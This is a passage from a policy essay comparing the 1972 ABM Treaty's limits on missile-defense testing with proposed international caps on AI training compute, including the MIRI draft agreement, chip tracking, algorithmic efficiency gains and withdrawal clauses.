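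The United States did not need to withdraw from the treaty for testing in 2001, but it did have to amend or leave the treaty to deploy interceptors in Alaska. The treaty allowed nearly everything the Pentagon was ready to test, apart from using a few radars. The first test that clearly needed the withdrawal and hit an ICBM target came in 2020. The threat Bush had named emerged in July 2017, when North Korea tested its first ICBM. By the end of that year the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors, which might have stopped a few North Korean missiles. The treaty would have prevented that defense unless Russia had agreed to an amendment.

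Putin has argued the opposite. On 1 March 2018 he presented several new weapons, including a very fast, maneuvering glide warhead called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo later named Poseidon. He said Russia had built them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty and ignored Russian objections. All three would avoid American interceptors designed to hit warheads coasting through space on predictable paths.

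The explanation is convenient for Putin, and some of it doesn't fit the dates. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, in response to SDI, while the treaty was still in force. Russia had no immediate need for such weapons either. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors could engage eleven of the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed Russia to deploy. Russian planners were more likely worried about what the Americans might build later, and the treaty had existed partly to limit that worry. In the 1990s, Russia had wanted limits on fast ship-based interceptors because it thought they might one day stop strategic missiles, and the *John Finn*'s success in 2020 partly justified that concern.

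China's buildup is even harder to attribute to the withdrawal. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. American missile defense is one likely reason, but the growth began long after 2002, as China was becoming richer and its rivalry with the United States was deepening.

The effect on Russia's older kinds of missile is easier to trace. START II would have required Russia to give up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by the end of 2007. Russia kept many of them, and it has developed a new one, Sarmat, to replace the largest. It might have done the same without the American withdrawal if the Senate had never approved the 1997 agreements, but the withdrawal gave Russia a reason to abandon START II, which it did the next day.

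## What the precedent suggests for limits on AI research and training

The ABM Treaty stopped mobile missile defenses at the testing stage, before either country had any to deploy. Some researchers want governments to take a similar approach to very powerful AI by limiting the computing used to produce it. Governments have not agreed to such a limit, but several groups have proposed one. The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty.

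An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. In a training run, computers adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches it tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps.

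### The draft agreement of November 2025

The draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its rules for training depend on the size of the run:

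- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training is banned above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improve.

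To enforce the limits, the two governments would track AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Under favorable assumptions, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small, unmonitored group of chips could not easily complete a banned training run.

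*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It has the same numerical limits as the November draft but gives authority to a council of fifteen countries, which would decide most matters by majority vote. In the November draft, the United States and China each have a veto.

### References to the ABM Treaty

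The November draft borrows its wording on "national technical means" of verification partly from the ABM Treaty, including the promise not to interfere with them. But it extends the term beyond satellites and other remote sensors to "cyber" capabilities. A government would probably be much less willing to leave its computers open to a rival's hackers than to leave the rival's satellites alone. The draft requires verification to respect international law, but that does not settle how much hacking the draft would protect.

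In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, compares the ABM Treaty to an agreement that would cap the computation in a training run. He finds them similar because the treaty limited both existing and future technology, and because each side gave up a possible military advantage. But he writes mainly about how such agreements end, and he thinks START may be the closest precedent. A survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), gives START, the INF Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as examples of treaties that researchers draw on when they discuss military AI.

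None of these works examines how Article V's line between research and development held up in practice. The comparisons below are therefore inferences from the treaty's history, not arguments from these works.

### Which stage of AI development resembles a field test

The United States held in 1972 that the ABM Treaty's ban on development applied from field testing onward, partly because satellites could detect field tests but not laboratory work. AI development has no outdoor stage, so it is less obvious where to draw a similar line.

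| Stage of AI work | Closest stage of missile defense | What outsiders can observe | Rule in the November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea for a better training method | Research on paper | Almost nothing, unless someone publishes or talks | Monitored or banned if it would greatly improve general-purpose AI |
| Experiment below 10²² FLOP | Laboratory test | Very little | Run allowed, but not if the research is banned |
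| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Field test of a prototype | The data center and its power use, but not the computation | Banned |
| Evaluation of a finished model | Test against a realistic target | Nothing without access to the model | Allowed, and inspectors may require it |
| Deployment | Deployment | Public services, but not private or military use | Allowed for existing models, on monitored chips |

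A large training run is the part of AI development most like a field test, because it needs equipment that is hard to hide. According to Scher and colleagues, a data center with 100,000 H100 chips is easy to detect from its size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

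A satellite can spot a data center but can't directly show whether it is training a model. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and their power use and heat offer only clues about which is happening. The Americans had this problem with the Soviet SA-5 radar, which was legal and visible, but which the Soviets might have been using to practice missile defense or merely to record a test.

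In 1985 the two governments largely solved the radar problem by agreeing to switch off air-defense radars during certain tests, so that nobody had to judge what the radars were for. A similar rule might work for AI. With the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could require slow cables and check those without knowing what the chips were computing. This would stop working if someone learned to train large models over slow connections, which is why the draft restricts research on how to do so.

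*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines, another measure that resembles Article V. A hidden or fortified data center, like a mobile missile defense, could give a country an advantage with little warning. Countries would give up little by agreeing to a ban while few of them had built such data centers.

The comparison with a field test also fails because a successful training run produces the finished product. After a successful interceptor test, a country still had to manufacture hundreds more interceptors and build sites for them, but a country can copy a trained model at almost no cost and run it on whatever suitable chips it has.

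This leaves very little time to respond to a violation. On the same assumptions as before, each H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 100,000 of them would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and one of 10²⁶ in about twelve days. McNamara expected about two years between detecting Soviet tests of multiple warheads and facing the finished weapon. The parties to an AI agreement have to get their warning earlier, by watching for new data centers and movements of chips.

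There are many chips to track. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. A thousand H100s, about 0.006 percent of that total, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. The draft would allow surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both agreed. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own site, although refusing would look bad.

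### How better methods wear down a limit on computation

The 1997 limit of five kilometers per second on targets for theater defenses rested on physics, so engineers could not get around it by designing a better rocket. By contrast, there is no known minimum amount of computation for a given level of AI capability. People learn from far less data than AI models do. Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that much more efficient training methods exist.

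They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and puts the factor between 16 and 60. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that a few models drive the result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so later models could match them with much less.

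The rate strongly affects how long a limit lasts. Suppose research continues freely and a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match that model after ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2, years. The last column below applies the same method to sixteen unmonitored H100s running for a year, which perform about 5 × 10²³ operations.

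| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ | Years until sixteen unmonitored H100s can match it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods have helped large developers more than small ones. Even so, an agreement that took about two and a half years to negotiate, as the ABM Treaty did, could be badly out of date by the time it was signed.

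In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released evidence that this is already a practical problem. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. Anthropic had earlier supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

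On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. The disclosure shows that a limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed some of the year's leading models, but it doesn't show that the November draft's limit is too high, since a model can use far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and still exceed 10²⁴.

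Finke accepts that a cap on computation would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The November draft therefore also restricts research.

### A ban on "frontier training runs"

Suppose two countries sign a treaty banning "frontier training runs", which it describes as "currently consisting of" runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later, a laboratory in one of the countries finds a method that reaches the same capability with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the computation. Does the treaty allow the laboratory to use the method?

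If the treaty's description is a complete list, as Sofaer thought the ABM Treaty's was, the laboratory may do the new run because it is far below the limit. If the treaty instead bans whatever does the job of a frontier training run, the new run is illegal. The narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty treated lasers this way. The country with the new method would have an obvious reason to prefer the first reading.

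The functional reading is closer to the purpose of such a treaty, but it is harder to apply to AI than to missile defense. An engineer could see from the plans for Zenith Star, SDI's orbiting laser, what it was meant to destroy. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a large AI model will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues settled for limiting computation, although they would have preferred to limit capability.

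The negotiators could try to measure function in advance by adjusting for better methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, software progress means needing less computation to reach the same capability. If a run uses *C* operations and its methods are *g* times as efficient as those in use when the treaty was signed, its effective size is:

E = C × g

For the new method, E is 5 × 10²² × 20, or 10²⁴ FLOP, which is exactly at the limit. But the two governments would have to agree on *g*. If the rate of progress is three times a year, *g* after two years is 9 and the effective size is 4.5 × 10²³, which is legal. If the rate is sixty times a year, *g* is 3,600 and the effective size is 1.8 × 10²⁶, which is 180 times the limit. Each government could find a published estimate to support its position.

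Limits on AI training could be based on a model's performance. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would not pass a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but warned that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

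Figures from Kaplan's article, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much this leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss but scores below o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have restricted it first. Developers could also shift the numbers by changing how they train or test a model, and such a limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A limit on computation alone can also mislead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more work into post-training a smaller model.

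The November draft avoids most of this argument by listing permitted techniques instead of banned ones. Any training run above 10²² FLOP must use approved techniques, so our imaginary laboratory could not use its new method until the agreement's technical body added it to the list. Agreed Statement D similarly kept either country from deploying a new kind of fixed missile defense until both had agreed, but the draft applies the principle earlier, to training.

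If the method were ten times better still, the run would need only 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and would not require approval. The case would then depend on the draft's research rules, which restrict work that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for superintelligence. "Dramatically" is likely to cause as much trouble as "capable of substituting for" did in the ABM Treaty. Thirty successive improvements that each save 10 percent would cut the computation by a factor of about 24, though none would look dramatic alone. The annotated treaty is stricter and covers any research that makes frontier AI development more efficient.

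Someone also has to be able to lower the limit. Under the November draft, the technical body's director can do so at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The country that benefits from the new method could therefore restore the old limit by refusing to approve the change. Under the annotated treaty, a majority of the fifteen-country council could overrule that country. That would work better here, but a great power would be less likely to sign a treaty that let other countries outvote it. American opponents of the 1997 memorandum on the ABM Treaty's membership also feared being outvoted.

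### Restricting research as well as training

The ABM Treaty did not limit research because nobody could verify a ban on it. The Soviets proposed banning "purposeful" research on space weapons in 1985 but dropped the idea within about a year, partly for the same reason. The November draft would revive this kind of limit by restricting research on how to train AI more efficiently, how to train it outside monitored facilities, and how to make better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not also advance general-purpose AI.

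Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because few people can do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people or fewer are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers and track their jobs, and governments could offer asylum to informants. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in medium-sized training runs, which would be evidence that someone had broken the research rules.

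This plan is more practical than trying to inspect every laboratory notebook, but it assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues, writing in the summer of 2025, thought existing models could not obviously contribute much toward superintelligence. A year later that was changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems taking over more of the work of building their successors. Officials can't interview a model about its loyalties or offer it asylum, so they would need to monitor what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder than detecting the training of new ones.

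Another approach is to limit how much computing a company uses for research, since even small experiments need chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which companies would log everything their chips do and let auditors check the records. In one example, the share of computing going to research that improves AI capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

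This would catch thousands of small experiments that a limit on single runs would miss. However, auditors would have to separate research on capabilities from other research, and the same experiment might help make a model both safer and more capable. The Soviet proposal of 1985 had the same difficulty. Complete records would give auditors better evidence than satellite images of a laboratory, but they would still have to judge the purpose of the research.

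### Leaving an AI agreement

The November draft copies the familiar withdrawal clause about "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized a country's "supreme interests". It doubles the ABM Treaty's notice period to twelve months and requires a country that leaves to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If that country later tried to build superintelligence, the other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

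The condition is there because a country with enough chips could complete a banned training run quickly. The United States, by contrast, took two years after leaving the ABM Treaty to put its first interceptor in a silo in Alaska. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its most advanced computers because a treaty it was leaving required it. The draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country disable the other's chips. These would have to be in place long before any country wanted to leave.

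Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long. He wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because countries' use of such clauses in the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was controversial. But when the United States lawfully gave notice in 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, Russia received a stated reason and had six months to react before the limits ended. A government that is determined to leave but has no legal way to do so may cheat instead.

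### Would military powers accept limits on training?

Article V barely constrained either country in 1972, because space-based lasers were far off and research on them remained legal. By 1985, however, the United States wanted to test missile defenses in space.

Limits on AI training would start out closer to the situation of 1985. Companies already conduct the runs that the November draft would ban, and governments think the results matter for national power. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) notes that leaders of great powers often compare AI development to an arms race, arguing that countries that fall behind will lose their standing. The United States would give up more than China, because it is about seven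 months ahead by the estimate Finke uses.

A limit that more closely followed Article V would ban only training runs larger than anyone has yet attempted. Governments would find this easier to accept, since nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. It would also offer less protection, because developers could do more and more below the limit as methods improved.

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The two governments' discussions since then have concerned how militaries use AI. They had agreed in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 they were reportedly discussing a promise with Russia to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Such a promise would not limit which models each country could train.

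The November draft has no military exemption. A defense ministry that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to report its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run. Inspections could be lighter at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. The draft would still allow many military systems. A small model for recognizing tanks, for example, might need no approval.

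The main reason to bind defense programs is that a model's owner has little effect on how dangerous it is. If the fear is losing control of a very capable model, a military's model is as worrying as a company's, and secrecy might make its faults harder to notice. An exemption would also be easy to abuse. A government could hire a company to train a model under a defense contract, then use it for anything. The Soviets claimed that even the huge radar near Krasnoyarsk had an exempt purpose.

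The data used to train a military model could reveal a country's weapons, plans and sources of intelligence, so a government that had to show it to a rival would probably refuse to sign an agreement. The Pentagon would not even tell the Soviets how it defined the ABM Treaty's key terms. An agreement that bound only companies would still limit most of today's largest training runs.

The ABM Treaty offers some support for applying limits on AI training to the military, since the treaty limited almost nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their most important weapons programs, but they checked each other's compliance by satellite and left laboratories alone. This suggests limiting how much computing a defense program may use for training while letting it keep its data secret. Inspectors could count chips and check cables without reading the data. But they might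 miss a new method that made a small training run very powerful, so this approach would be weakest where algorithms were improving fastest.

### The case for waiting until deployment

Some people think governments should regulate how AI is used, not how it is trained, because many of the harms they worry about come from use. Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research center on nuclear disarmament, describes a military targeting failure involving a school, in which an American system called Maven had relied on old data that still listed the site as a military compound. A rule requiring someone to check the data might have corrected it, but no limit on training would have.

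Limits on training also have major drawbacks. The same model can help a doctor, a programmer and a weapons designer, so a limit meant for one affects the others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up useful technology and require monitoring that a government could abuse. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that developing AI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggests that the world may already have lost the power to stop AI's advance and should focus on rules for its use.

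These arguments are strongest for models that people can still correct or switch off. They are weaker for a model that might be dangerous as soon as it exists, because a company can use it for its own research before releasing it, and thieves can copy it. Once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which is harder than controlling the few organizations able to train it. The superpowers limited mobile missile defenses before deployment for a similar reason.

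Governments could begin with a step less demanding than a ban or full inspections. Scher and colleagues propose that, before any limits on training, the United States and China share the locations and capacities of their data centers and notify each other before major training runs. The ABM Treaty's members similarly agreed in 1997 to give ten days' notice of certain theater defense tests, though that agreement never entered into force.
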